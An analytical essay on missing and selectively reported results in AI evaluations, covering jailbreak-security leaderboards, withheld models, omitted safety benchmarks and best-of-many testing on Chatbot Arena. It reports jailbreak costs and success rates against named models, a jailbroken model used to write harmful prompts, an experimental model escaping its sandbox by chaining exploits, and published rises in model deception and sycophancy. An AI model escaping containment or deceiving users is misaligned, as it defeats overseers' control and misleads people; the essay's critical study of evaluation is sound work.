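In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI argues that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try others, so everyone's security depends greatly on the weakest frontier models within reach. The relevant measure is then the cost of breaking the weakest model. FAR.AI estimated that an attacker with its tools would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, so the weakest model costs at most about $58 to break, whatever the untested models are like. Finding one weak model is enough to establish that there is a problem, but evaluators would have to test every model an attacker could reach to establish that there is none.

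When some models go untested, evaluators can estimate the average score more reliably than the lowest score. Suppose they test 19 of 20 models, chosen at random. Their average differs from the average for all 20 by only a twentieth of the gap between the missing model's score and the average of the other 19. But there is a 5% chance that the missing model is the weakest, and the 19 scores put no limit on how weak it is. If evaluators test only four of the 20, again chosen at random, the chance that they miss the weakest is 80%.

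FAR.AI had almost certainly found a weaker model already. Its *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) reported that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, 98–100% of the time. A public jailbreak written for the previous version still worked unchanged. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write harmful requests for the leaderboard's tests. The leaderboard includes only closed models, whose developers can add defences around the model that an attacker cannot remove. That is reasonable for a comparison of hosted services, but it excludes a large part of the field that FAR.AI's argument is about.

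A claim about a single model does not depend on which other models the evaluators tested. Grok 4.5's 63 universal jailbreaks would be just as bad if no other model had been tested. But such a claim does require enough tests of that model, especially if the result is good. FAR.AI's toolkit can form more than 100 million attacks by combining its components. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks works, the usual 95% upper limit on the share that would work is about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Claude Fable 5's clean result is therefore compatible with roughly 300,000 working attacks in the same pool. The 500 attacks that an expert put together also failed, which is reassuring, but FAR.AI left out methods that adapt to a model's responses.

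### Models that developers hold back

Readers of capability results usually want to know the best score among all existing systems, and missing models make it look too low. The best public score, if accurate, is a lower bound on that maximum and does not show how much better the best unreleased system is.

Early in 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because of concerns about the risks, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). Ordinary evaluators could not test Mythos because Anthropic considered it too dangerous, so its scores on tests of dangerous abilities were missing not at random. Some outsiders did get access, including the UK's AI Security Institute, whose evaluation of the model's cyber capabilities Timm and colleagues cite. Third parties can therefore test a restricted model, but only if the developer gives them access.

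In a table, a system that outsiders could not test can look the same as one they did not test. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its data include Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, published on 8 May 2026 and marked as unreleased, and Gemma 4 31B, an open model that Google DeepMind released in April. Neither has an index score. Outsiders could not have tested the first without Google's help, but they could have tested the second at any time after its release.

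Developers let some outsiders test models before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes inviting experts to evaluate its frontier models. For GPT-5, testers received early versions, and at least one had access with the safety filters disabled, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Evaluators could publish without OpenAI's approval if they ran their tests independently on the released version. If a model is never released, that permission doesn't apply, so an outside evaluator may have a score that the public cannot see, and readers must rely on whatever the developer chooses to report.

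### How the delay distorts trends

OpenAI's o3 model is an example of this delay. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. The full delay was longer, since OpenAI must have had the model for some time before announcing it, although OpenAI may have spent part of the delay improving the version it released. Developers rarely say when their staff began to use a model.

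GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for roughly a year from March 2023, but no later model has led for much more than three months. With a four-month delay like o3's, the top model in a public table may be one that its developer has already surpassed.

Delay affects the level of a trend and may also affect its slope. Suppose the best existing model improves by *g* points a month, and the public sees each model *L* months late. The best public score is then *gL* points too low. If *L* never changes, the public trend has the right slope. If *L* changes at a steady rate, the slope becomes

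public growth per month = *g* × (1 − monthly change in *L*)

If progress is 1.5 points a month, it totals 18 points in a year. If the delay *L* grows from two months to five during that year, public scores gain only 13.5 points. If it shrinks from five months to two, they gain 22.5. A forecaster could mistake the first case for a slowdown and the second for an acceleration, though progress was the same in both. Testing more released models would not correct this error.

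Release dates also give an imprecise measure of the gap between open and closed models. The open model GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, scores 152.7 on Epoch AI's index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.4 and was released about seven months earlier, on 18 November 2025. If Google had Gemini 3 Pro working four months before its release, it had a model at that level eleven months before the public could download a comparable open one. Z.ai probably also had GLM-5.2 for a while before releasing it, so the gap between the two companies may have been shorter. These estimates are also uncertain because the index's margin of error for GLM-5.2 runs from 149.0 to 159.7.

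GPT-5.5 Pro led GLM-5.2, an open model, by 8.6 points when GLM-5.2 came out. The real gap between closed and open models would be larger if a developer had a stronger closed model that it had not released. Models with unpublished weights could not narrow the gap, because a model is not open until its developer publishes the weights.

### Should a board cover only what people can use?

Unreleased models do not belong on a leaderboard used to choose a product or compare the safeguards of current services, because buyers cannot buy them and most attackers cannot reach them. Such a leaderboard is incomplete only if it leaves out released models. Excluding unreleased models also makes the search for the weakest safeguard more manageable, although the search still has to include open models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because anyone can use them.

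The objection doesn't help a reader who wants to know how capable AI has become or how fast it is improving. It also doesn't address accidents inside a company, which can happen before any customer has access to a model. FAR.AI's launch post mentions a developer's disclosure that an experimental model had chained several exploits to escape its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

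## Results that developers leave out of their reports

Even a popular public model that appears in every table can have missing results. Its developer may publish scores on a dozen coding and mathematics tests but none on bias. If the developer ran a bias test and withheld the result, this is selective reporting across tests.

An empty cell in a results table does not prove that the developer withheld a result. The developer may not have run the test, may have used a different test of the same thing, or may publish the result months later. Whoever compiled the table may also have overlooked a published result.

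OpenAI's handling of StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks, is a borderline case. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, gives scores on a version of the test that excludes the examples on which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, were consistently safe. This fits the definition because OpenAI left out results it had. But OpenAI disclosed its rule for excluding examples, and including them would have made its models look better.

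### Few safety results in common

The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of AI by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists which benchmark results developers reported for seven well-known models. One table covers nine capability benchmarks, including science questions, competition mathematics and software repair. The other covers nine "responsible AI" benchmarks: BBQ (social bias), HarmBench and StrongREJECT (harmful requests), Cybench (hacking), WMDP (knowledge useful for weapons), SimpleQA (factual accuracy), Toxic WildChat, and two tests of manipulation, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay.

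| Model | Capability results (of 9) | Responsible AI results (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 (57%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |

Stanford HAI writes that almost all frontier developers report capability results. Reporting is nearly complete for three of the models, but across all seven only 57% of the capability cells are filled. Safety results are still much sparser and harder to compare across models. Any two of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 have at least seven capability benchmarks in common, but GPT-5.2's only responsible AI result is for StrongREJECT, which no other developer reported. Of the 21 possible pairs of models, only Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral 3 Large could have a responsible AI benchmark in common.

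At least three of the table's blanks are wrong, because xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives results for WMDP, Cybench and MakeMeSay. Adding them brings the total to 8 of 63, or 13%. The tick for GPT-5.2 on StrongREJECT is also misleading, because the score comes from OpenAI's filtered version of the benchmark and can't be compared with other companies' scores on the original.

Some results are missing because the developer chose a different test. OpenAI has no BBQ result for GPT-5.2, but it tested for bias with its own method, which checks whether answers change with the user's name. xAI measured lying and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with two public tests that are not among Stanford HAI's nine. Because the tests differ, readers can learn something about each model but little about which is safer.

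Such gaps existed by November 2024, when *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, listed 24 prominent models against five safety tests and marked which of the 120 combinations already had a public result. Seventeen had a full result, and nine had one only for an earlier version of the model. The other 94 (78%) had none, and 13 models had no result of either kind on any test. Anthropic's models accounted for ten of the 17 full results, including all three on a test built from Anthropic's own data. These figures overstate how much developers reported, because they also include results that a benchmark's creators reported.

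Developers may have left out these results because they had no agreed list of tests to run. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and others had used only 12 to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Cost explains little of the gap, since 20 of the 24 models had no result even on SimpleSafetyTests, one of the five tests, which has only 100 prompts.

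### What release reports cover

The largest study of such gaps, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, covers more than named benchmarks. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of the latter by outsiders. They scored each for detail on seven social impacts. A score of 0 means that the source does not mention the impact, 1 that it mentions it vaguely, 2 that it gives a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 that it gives a result with enough method for a reader to understand it. Two people independently scored 390 items and agreed exactly on 85% of them.

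| Social impact | Release reports with nothing on it | Third-party entries |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Labour of data workers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

Outsiders supply many of the missing results on content and bias, which they can test by sending prompts to a model. They supply no results on the people who label training data and moderate content, because only the developer knows who these workers are and how it treats them.

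Reuel and colleagues' main comparison, an average score of 0.77 for developers' own reporting against 2.64 for third parties, exaggerates the difference in quality. A developer's release report gets a zero for every subject it omits, whereas a third-party study of bias apparently gets no zero for omitting privacy. The developers' average is about 1.7 if only the subjects covered in each release report are counted. Developers therefore still explain their results less fully than third parties do, but much of the gap comes from subjects they leave out. Neither average measures how well the models performed, so a detailed account of a terrible result would score 3.

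Reporting on environmental impact has declined most clearly. The average score was 2.25 for the four models in the sample from the third quarter of 2022, and 0.18 for the eleven from the same quarter of 2025. A changing mix of developers could explain part of the decline, but Reuel and colleagues also found that individual companies were reporting less. Meta, for example, reported on bias in some detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release.

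The trend for bias is less steady. The average fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and rebounded to 1.09 in the third. Each of these quarters had only 11 to 22 models, so a few thorough reports can move the average a lot.

### Why missing results might be worse

Many readers suspect that the results they can't see are worse than those they can. The simplest argument for this has three premises:

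1. The developer ran the test.
2. The developer saw the result before deciding whether to publish it.
3. The developer left the result out because it was bad.

When all three premises hold, the result is missing not at random, and the published results look better than the full results would. The premises may hold for one empty cell but not for another, so the practical question is how often all three hold.

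Models may do worse on the subjects that developers leave out of their reports even if nobody has hidden a score. A developer that expects a bad score may decide not to run the test. It may also neglect a subject altogether, neither training the model to do well on it nor testing whether it does. An academic whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that companies focus on toxic output because it threatens their reputation more than bias and unequal performance do. If developers both work hardest and report most on toxicity, their models will probably do worse on the subjects they leave out.

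### Did the developer run the test?

Developers withhold the results of some tests they run. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complained that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly described a test as informative without giving the result, and that Anthropic's much longer report on Claude Opus 4.5 did the same in several places. Stanford HAI notes that the leading companies test their models internally and rarely disclose the results on shared benchmarks.

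In other cases, developers probably have no result to withhold. A model designer at a US company told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. A staff member at a non-profit blamed a lack of researchers. Someone who evaluates models at a company in France said that most social impacts lack meaningful tests, and that designing new ones takes a lot of time.

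Reports seldom help readers tell these cases apart. Reuel and colleagues looked for but found no documents in which a developer openly stated that it had not evaluated one of the seven impacts. Their interview questions included one about tests that a company had run but not reported, and why, but the paper gives no count of the answers. The share of empty cells for which a developer has an unreported result is therefore unknown.

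Developers publish some results only after releasing a model. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reported on 17 July 2025 that the model had no published safety results. About five weeks later, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) covered two public tests, one of harmful tasks carried out by AI agents and one of attempts to hijack them. A table compiled in July would have shown these results as missing, with no sign that they would appear later. Reuel and colleagues also found longer delays. OpenAI published its fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after the model, so buyers who chose a model in the meantime had to do without them.

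### Did the developer see the result first?

A developer that chooses its tests in advance and publishes all the results cannot hide a bad score. Some reports seem to partly follow this practice. For Grok 4.1, xAI reused the refusal test from its two previous model cards, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 compares the new models with GPT-5.1 on many tests. Using the same tests in each report also makes omissions easier to notice, because readers can check whether a test from the previous report is missing.

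Developers sometimes change which tests they report, and they can do so after seeing the results. xAI reported that Grok 4.1 solved 39% of the hacking challenges in Cybench, down from 43% for Grok 4. The hacking chapter of xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has sections on two other tests, CyberGym and HackerBench, but none on Cybench. xAI may have wanted harder or more realistic tests, or it may have disliked the trend. The change of tests alone doesn't favour either explanation.

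Even a list of tests fixed in advance can be selective, because the developer knows how its earlier models scored. Successive models from one company often share strengths and weaknesses, so a developer that drops a test after one model does badly probably avoids a bad score for the next model without running the test on it.

### Did the developer leave it out because it was bad?

Another of Reuel and colleagues' interviewees, who develops evaluations at a company in Canada, came closest to confirming this. The interviewee said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies report nothing about it because "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". However, the interviewee was speaking about companies in general and did not describe taking part in such a decision. The remark is also about silence on a whole subject, which a company can maintain without measuring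 anything, as may have happened with the closed models missing from the energy rankings.

The US model designer gave a different reason for silence about bias, saying that bias was not a priority and that, because of the political climate, it was "something we downplay". This is also a concern about reputation, but it doesn't depend on the score, because a company that wants to avoid the subject would leave out a good result as readily as a bad one.

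The interviews can't show which motive is more common, because Reuel and colleagues spoke to only ten people, five of them at companies, whom they found through their own contacts and referrals. Still, the accounts are compatible. Poor methods and a lack of staff are good explanations for the gaps in privacy and labour, which developers have rarely covered, but not for the decline in environmental reporting, which developers had already shown they could do.

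Release reports from companies and non-profits both score 0.56 on average, and those from universities score 0.77. This suggests that fear of embarrassment doesn't explain most of the gaps, because non-profits and universities have less to sell and would otherwise report far more than companies. The difference is large on environmental costs, where companies score 0.59, non-profits 1.33 and universities 1.50. On bias, companies score higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.50 or less for the others. Embarrassment or secrecy may well matter for environmental reporting, though the scoring also gives some credit for naming the hardware used, which developers of open models do more freely.

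Developers do publish some bad results:

| Model and measure (lower is better) | Previous model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Thinking: dishonesty under pressure | 43% | 49% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking: sycophancy | 7% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking: deceptive answers about a missing image, strict format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking: deception in impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant: unsafe answers on filtered StrongREJECT | 2.4% | 12.2% |

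These results show that developers don't publish only what flatters them. But the results they withhold may be even worse, and a developer may publish a setback mainly when it has an explanation ready. OpenAI attributed part of the rise in made-up answers about missing images to prompts that demanded a strict format, such as a single integer. xAI wrote that honesty training had reduced lying in Grok 4.1 but did not comment on the rise since Grok 4.

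Developers also leave out results because they are too good. OpenAI's models scored close to the maximum on its older tests of forbidden content, so it introduced harder tests based on cases that its existing models handled badly. This lowered its published scores. On tests of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP, a high score is a sign of both ability and danger, so it isn't clear whether a developer would want to hide a high score or a low one.

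An invented example shows how these motives could combine. Suppose that out of every 100 missing results, developers never ran 60, dropped 15 because the test had become too easy, and hid 25 because they were bad. Suppose also that the tests never run would have come out at the published average, the easy ones 12 points above it and the hidden ones 16 points below. The missing results then differ from the published average by

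0.15 × 12 − 0.25 × 16 = −2.2 points

If 92% of all results are missing, as in Stanford HAI's table of responsible AI benchmarks, the published average is about 2 points too high (0.92 × 2.2). That error is small for the field as a whole, even though a quarter of the missing results in this example are bad ones that developers withheld. For a buyer who chooses a model with one of these withheld results, the error is about 16 points.

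### Running the omitted tests

Outsiders could settle whether missing results are worse than published ones by running every test on every model that is open to testing. They would then compare their scores on the tests each developer reported at release with their scores on the tests it left out.

Comparing outsiders' scores on reported and omitted tests can't by itself show that developers leave out bad results, because the omitted tests may be harder and the developers that omit them may have weaker models. Suppose outsiders run one test, and the models whose developers reported a result average 78 points while the others average 62. If the second group also trails by 12 points on tests that both groups reported, its weaker models account for 12 of the 16 points. Only the remaining 4 points suggest that developers left out results that were bad by their own standards. This method can't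 detect a hard test that every developer avoids, because no model would have a reported score on it.

The outsiders would also have to rerun the reported tests. If developers' favourable settings add 5 points to every score they publish, comparing those scores with outsiders' scores on the omitted tests would show a 5-point gap even if no developer had hidden anything. The outsiders would also have to test soon after release, because companies update their models. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published at launch.

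HELM Safety has most of the data needed to compare reported and omitted tests, since Kaiyom and colleagues ran all five tests on all 24 models, but it could support only a weak comparison. Only eight models had a full earlier result on some tests and none on others, and four of those were Anthropic's. Any difference between reported and omitted tests could easily come from the particular strengths of Claude models. No published study seems to have made this comparison on a larger set of safety tests.

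Reproductions of reported safety scores also seem to be rare, although developers' own corrections show why they are needed. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that its earlier model cards had reported refusal results only for English prompts, although the test was meant to cover six languages. Five days after publishing its *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 on 12 August, xAI corrected results on four tests, including those for self-harm and dishonesty. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 records that the company replaced its scores on the public questions of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test, with scores that the test's organisers had reported on questions kept partly private. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had trained the model on some of the public questions.

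If outsiders found that omitted results were worse than published ones, that would establish the argument's conclusion but not its premises. The same gap would appear if developers hid bad scores, avoided tests they expected to fail, or neglected the subjects those tests cover. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need the developers' internal records of which tests they ran and when they decided what to publish.

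## Private testing of many versions and publication of the best

A developer can privately test several versions of a model on the same leaderboard and publish only the highest score. When a developer leaves a test out of its report, readers can see that the model has no score on it, but here the table has no empty cells because the missing scores belong to versions that readers don't know about.

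Omitting a whole test mainly misleads readers about the missing results, but publishing only the best of several private variants also makes the published score unreliable, because the top variant probably scored highest partly by luck. The best-documented case is on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on public votes, where Meta tested many variants before it released Llama 4.

### From votes to scores

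Chatbot Arena opened in May 2023 as a university project. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The organisers, who called themselves LMArena in 2025 and now use the name Arena, turn these votes into a ranking. They don't simply compare win rates, because some models face stronger opponents than others. They use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a strength βᵢ and assumes that

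P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes, and the organisers rescale them so that a model of strength β scores about 1000 + 174β. A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 20 points should win 53%. Two models can be compared without a direct contest if a chain of shared opponents links them.

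The scores are estimates from a limited number of votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that after n votes against evenly matched opponents, β has a standard error of 2/√n, or about 347/√n points on the Arena scale. The standard error is 20 points after 300 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

### How choosing the best score inflates it

Suppose a developer tests N variants that are all equally good, with a true score of μ. Variant k gets a measured score of μ + σZₖ, where σ is the standard error and the Zₖ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The developer publishes the highest score. Since μ and σ are the same for every variant,

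expected published score = μ + σ × a(N), where a(N) = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_N)]

To calculate a(N), let Φ(x) be the probability that one draw falls below x, and φ(x) its density. All N draws fall below x with probability Φ(x)^N. The density of the largest draw is the derivative of this, N Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x), so

a(N) = ∫ x N Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx

For ten variants, a(10) is 1.54, so with a standard error of 20 points, the published score is about 31 points too high on average.

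| Variants tested | a(N) | Inflation with an error of 20 points | Inflation after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 11 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 23 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 31 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 40 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 45 | 14 |

The best of ten scores is too high unless all ten variants scored too low by chance, which happens one time in 1,024. A competitor with an equally good model tested only once would trail by 31 points on average. Each extra variant adds less inflation than the one before, so a developer would need more than 500 variants to double the inflation it gets from ten. More votes reduce the inflation because they shrink σ.

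*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies the same formula to a sample of 4,676 Arena contests. For 27 variants, the gain was 56, 45 or 32 points, depending on the evaluation configuration. These figures are high for the live leaderboard, where the median model has 3,464 votes at launch. The calculation above gives about 12 points for that many votes.

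### A lucky version, a better version and a different version

In practice, variants differ in quality. Suppose their true scores vary with a standard deviation of τ, in addition to the measurement error σ. The winner's published score then exceeds the average variant's true score by a(N) × √(τ² + σ²). On average, a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of this lead is real and the rest is luck. For ten variants:

| True spread τ | Error σ | Winner's lead over the average variant | Real part | Luck |
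|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| 20 | 20 | 44 | 22 | 22 |
| 0 | 6.3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 32 | 29 | 3 |

Only the part of the best version's lead that comes from luck makes its published score wrong. The rest is a real advantage of the model that the developer releases, and users benefit from it, though it may reflect only a better fit to the voters' tastes. Willison (2025) notes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do well there.

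A developer can also publish a score for one version and release another, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. The version on the leaderboard was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had customised to please human voters. The organisers said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model, and promised to add the public version (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that the public version did significantly worse. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the results "were fudged a little bit" and said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

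More votes would not have solved this problem, because even a perfectly accurate score for the experimental version could have misled people who downloaded the public version.

### How researchers found the private variants

Singh and colleagues examined Chatbot Arena from January 2024 to April 2025. They combined records of about two million contests with 14,300 entries from past leaderboards, covering 243 public models from 42 developers. The organisers remove private variants from the data they release, so the team also ran a script that visited the site about 150 times a day between January and March 2025.

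In each of 5,864 contests, the script asked the two anonymous models who they were. This should not have affected the ranking, because the site discards votes when a model reveals its identity. The team attributed a private variant to a developer if its answers consistently named that developer. On the main leaderboard, they found 27 variants from Meta, ten from Google, seven from Amazon and none from any academic laboratory. They found another 16 from Meta on the separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, which brought Meta's total to 43.

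The attributions rely on models' answers about who made them, and these can be wrong. Some of LMArena's own test systems, for example, said they were ChatGPT. For seven of Meta's 27 variants, the attribution rests on four or fewer answers each. The organisers did not dispute the count in their published reply, however. The script ran just before the Llama 4 launch, so Meta's total may be unusually high compared with those of developers that had no launch to prepare.

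Several members of the team work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the Arena and would gain if competitors lost an advantage. The paper discloses this conflict of interest. The project began after Cohere noticed that the site was showing its Aya Expanse model to voters less often than closed models. The conflict is a reason to be careful with the paper's harsher judgements, but it doesn't affect the mathematics of choosing the best score.

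### The simulations and the live tests

The team simulated a developer whose variants scored 1200 on average. For this simulation, the paper's summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from 20. By the formula above, the first gain would require a total spread of 65 points between measured scores, and the second a spread of 27. The smaller gain is more plausible, though The Decoder's report repeated the larger one. In another simulation, a developer whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger competitor by testing several variants and publishing the best.

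The team couldn't see the scores of Meta's or Google's private variants, so they ran live tests with Cohere's models. First they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about ±21 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable.

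They then submitted two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B that had both been candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models ranked between them. The gap is about twice its standard error, so at least some of it is probably real. But the paper describes the two scores as "the extreme ends" of those obtained, which suggests that a typical gap would be smaller.

These tests show that a developer can move several places up the leaderboard by choosing between two versions. They can't show how much Meta gained from testing 27 versions, because that depends on how much the versions differed and how many votes each received.

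### Unequal exposure and silent removals

The site also showed some developers' models far more often than others. On its busiest day in the sample, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in about 34% of contests. The equivalent figures were 22% for xAI, 18% for Meta and 3.3% for the start-up Reka. This measure has its own selection problem, because developers with more models have more chances of a high figure. OpenAI's figure also comes from a day with only 100 contests, though chance could hardly explain a tenfold difference between OpenAI and Reka.

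A model that appears more often gets a more precise score, and its developer collects more of the voters' prompts. In the team's tests, running three variants instead of one raised Cohere's share of prompts from 5.9% to 19.4%. The team also trained versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. As that data rose from none to 70% of the training mixture, the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the Arena. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. The Arena data therefore seems to have improved the model mainly on Arena-style prompts.

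Later votes can be missing too, because the site stops showing many models. Singh and colleagues call a model silently deprecated if it averaged ten or fewer contests between 3 March and 23 April 2025. By this measure the site had dropped 205 of the 243 public models, while the official list of removals had 47. At least nine models must be in both groups, because the two figures add up to 252. Including official removals, the site had dropped 89% of fully open models, 88% of models with open weights and 80% of closed ones, so the bias against open models is modest by this measure.

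The organisers' policy allowed them to retire a model after 3,000 votes if its developer had released two newer ones in the same series, or if several competitors offered better models at the same price or less. If they followed this policy, public information alone determines which later votes are missing, so the votes are missing at random. The Bradley-Terry model can handle such gaps if the models' relative strengths stay the same.

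Models' strengths can change, however, because voters' prompts change. The share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but left the site early would keep a score based mostly on other languages.

Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% of the time on the second. Removing D before the second kind became common spared B many defeats, so B ranked too high and D too low. Removing a model can therefore distort the scores of the models that remain. In a separate simulation with seven models, rankings also went wrong when too few contests linked the models to one another.

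### The organisers' reply

In their first response, the organisers wrote that "we only publish the score for the model they release publicly." Willison objected that this doesn't address cherry-picking, and he is right, because a developer can wait for the results and then release whichever variant scored highest. The rule does forbid publishing one version's score under another's name, as happened with Maverick.

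LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* is more detailed and, most importantly, disputes the size of the gain. It objects that the simulated 100-point gain depends on an arbitrary choice of variance. In LMArena's own analysis, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes added about 11 points, and this gain shrank towards zero as new votes came in. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation does not separate luck from the choice of a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

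An appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates score inflation separately for identical variants and for variants that differ in quality. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, it gives an inflation of 17.7 points. For 50 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, it gives about 56 points, most of which would remain however many people voted. Both figures are somewhat too high because the appendix replaces a(N), the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, with √(2 ln N), which is accurate only for very large N. The exact factor gives 14 and 47 points, and only about 4 of the 47 are due to luck.

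The two sides' estimates of how much luck raises the score therefore differ by only a few points. They mainly disagree about whether choosing a better version counts as bias. LMArena is right if the leaderboard is meant to rank the models people can use. But a developer that can test 27 versions on real voters has an advantage over one that tests only one, even if the resulting score is accurate.

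On the other points:

- **Identical copies.** LMArena replied that the margins of error of the two Aya-Vision-8B scores overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. This is correct, but a developer that publishes the better of two scores benefits from exactly this noise.
- **Access.** LMArena wrote that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that in 2025 it had helped Cohere test nine, more than OpenAI or xAI. Its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It nevertheless promised to "explicitly state" that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear.
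- **Open models.** LMArena put their share of the leaderboard's data at 40.9%, and accused the paper of claiming 8.8%. The paper now gives 8.9% for fully open models and 29.7% for those with open weights, or 38.6% together, so little disagreement remains.
- **Training on Arena data.** LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as judge and is not the Arena itself. This is a fair limit on the result, though Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings.
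- **Exposure.** LMArena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

### What Arena changed

In the same reply, LMArena said it planned to mark a model's score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and to keep that mark until the model received 2,000 new votes after release. The label it introduced on 18 September 2025 is called "preliminary", according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. It applies to any model that the site tested anonymously before release, and stays until the model has enough new votes.

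New votes dilute the luck but don't remove it if the old votes still count. If ten equally good variants each get 2,000 votes before release, the best score is about 12 points too high. After 2,000 new votes, half of the winner's votes have been cast since it was selected, and the inflation falls to 6 points. After 8,000 new votes, it falls to 2.4 points. Arena could eliminate the inflation by counting only votes cast after release. It did something similar in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards from votes since 1 July, but it didn't give a reason or mention a general rule in the changelog.

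Arena made other changes that affect missing votes. Since July 2025 it has given less weight to contests between models that appear often, which widens the margins of error. In August 2025 it began including contests against unlisted models in its published vote counts, though these contests had always affected the scores. It also refers readers to a public list of removed models.

Developers can still test variants without publishing all the scores. Arena tells visitors that it adds a codenamed model's score to the public leaderboard if the developer releases the model and it meets the site's policy. Readers can't learn from the "preliminary" label how many other variants the developer tried, which is what Willison wanted to know. Singh and colleagues had proposed banning the withdrawal of scores and limiting the number of variants.

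### Luck at the top without private testing

The highest score on a leaderboard tends to be too high even if every developer enters one model and publishes its result, because it is the best of many noisy scores. The same is true of the score a developer publishes after privately testing many versions and choosing the best. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured it on 14 benchmarks.

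One of these was SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on 500 software tasks. Xu and colleagues drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and ranked all 173 models on them. They then measured how far the winner's score on that draw exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. They repeated this 5,000 times, averaged the excess and scaled it down to match the full test. The two models tied for first place had scored 79.2%, and the correction lowered this to 78.3%.

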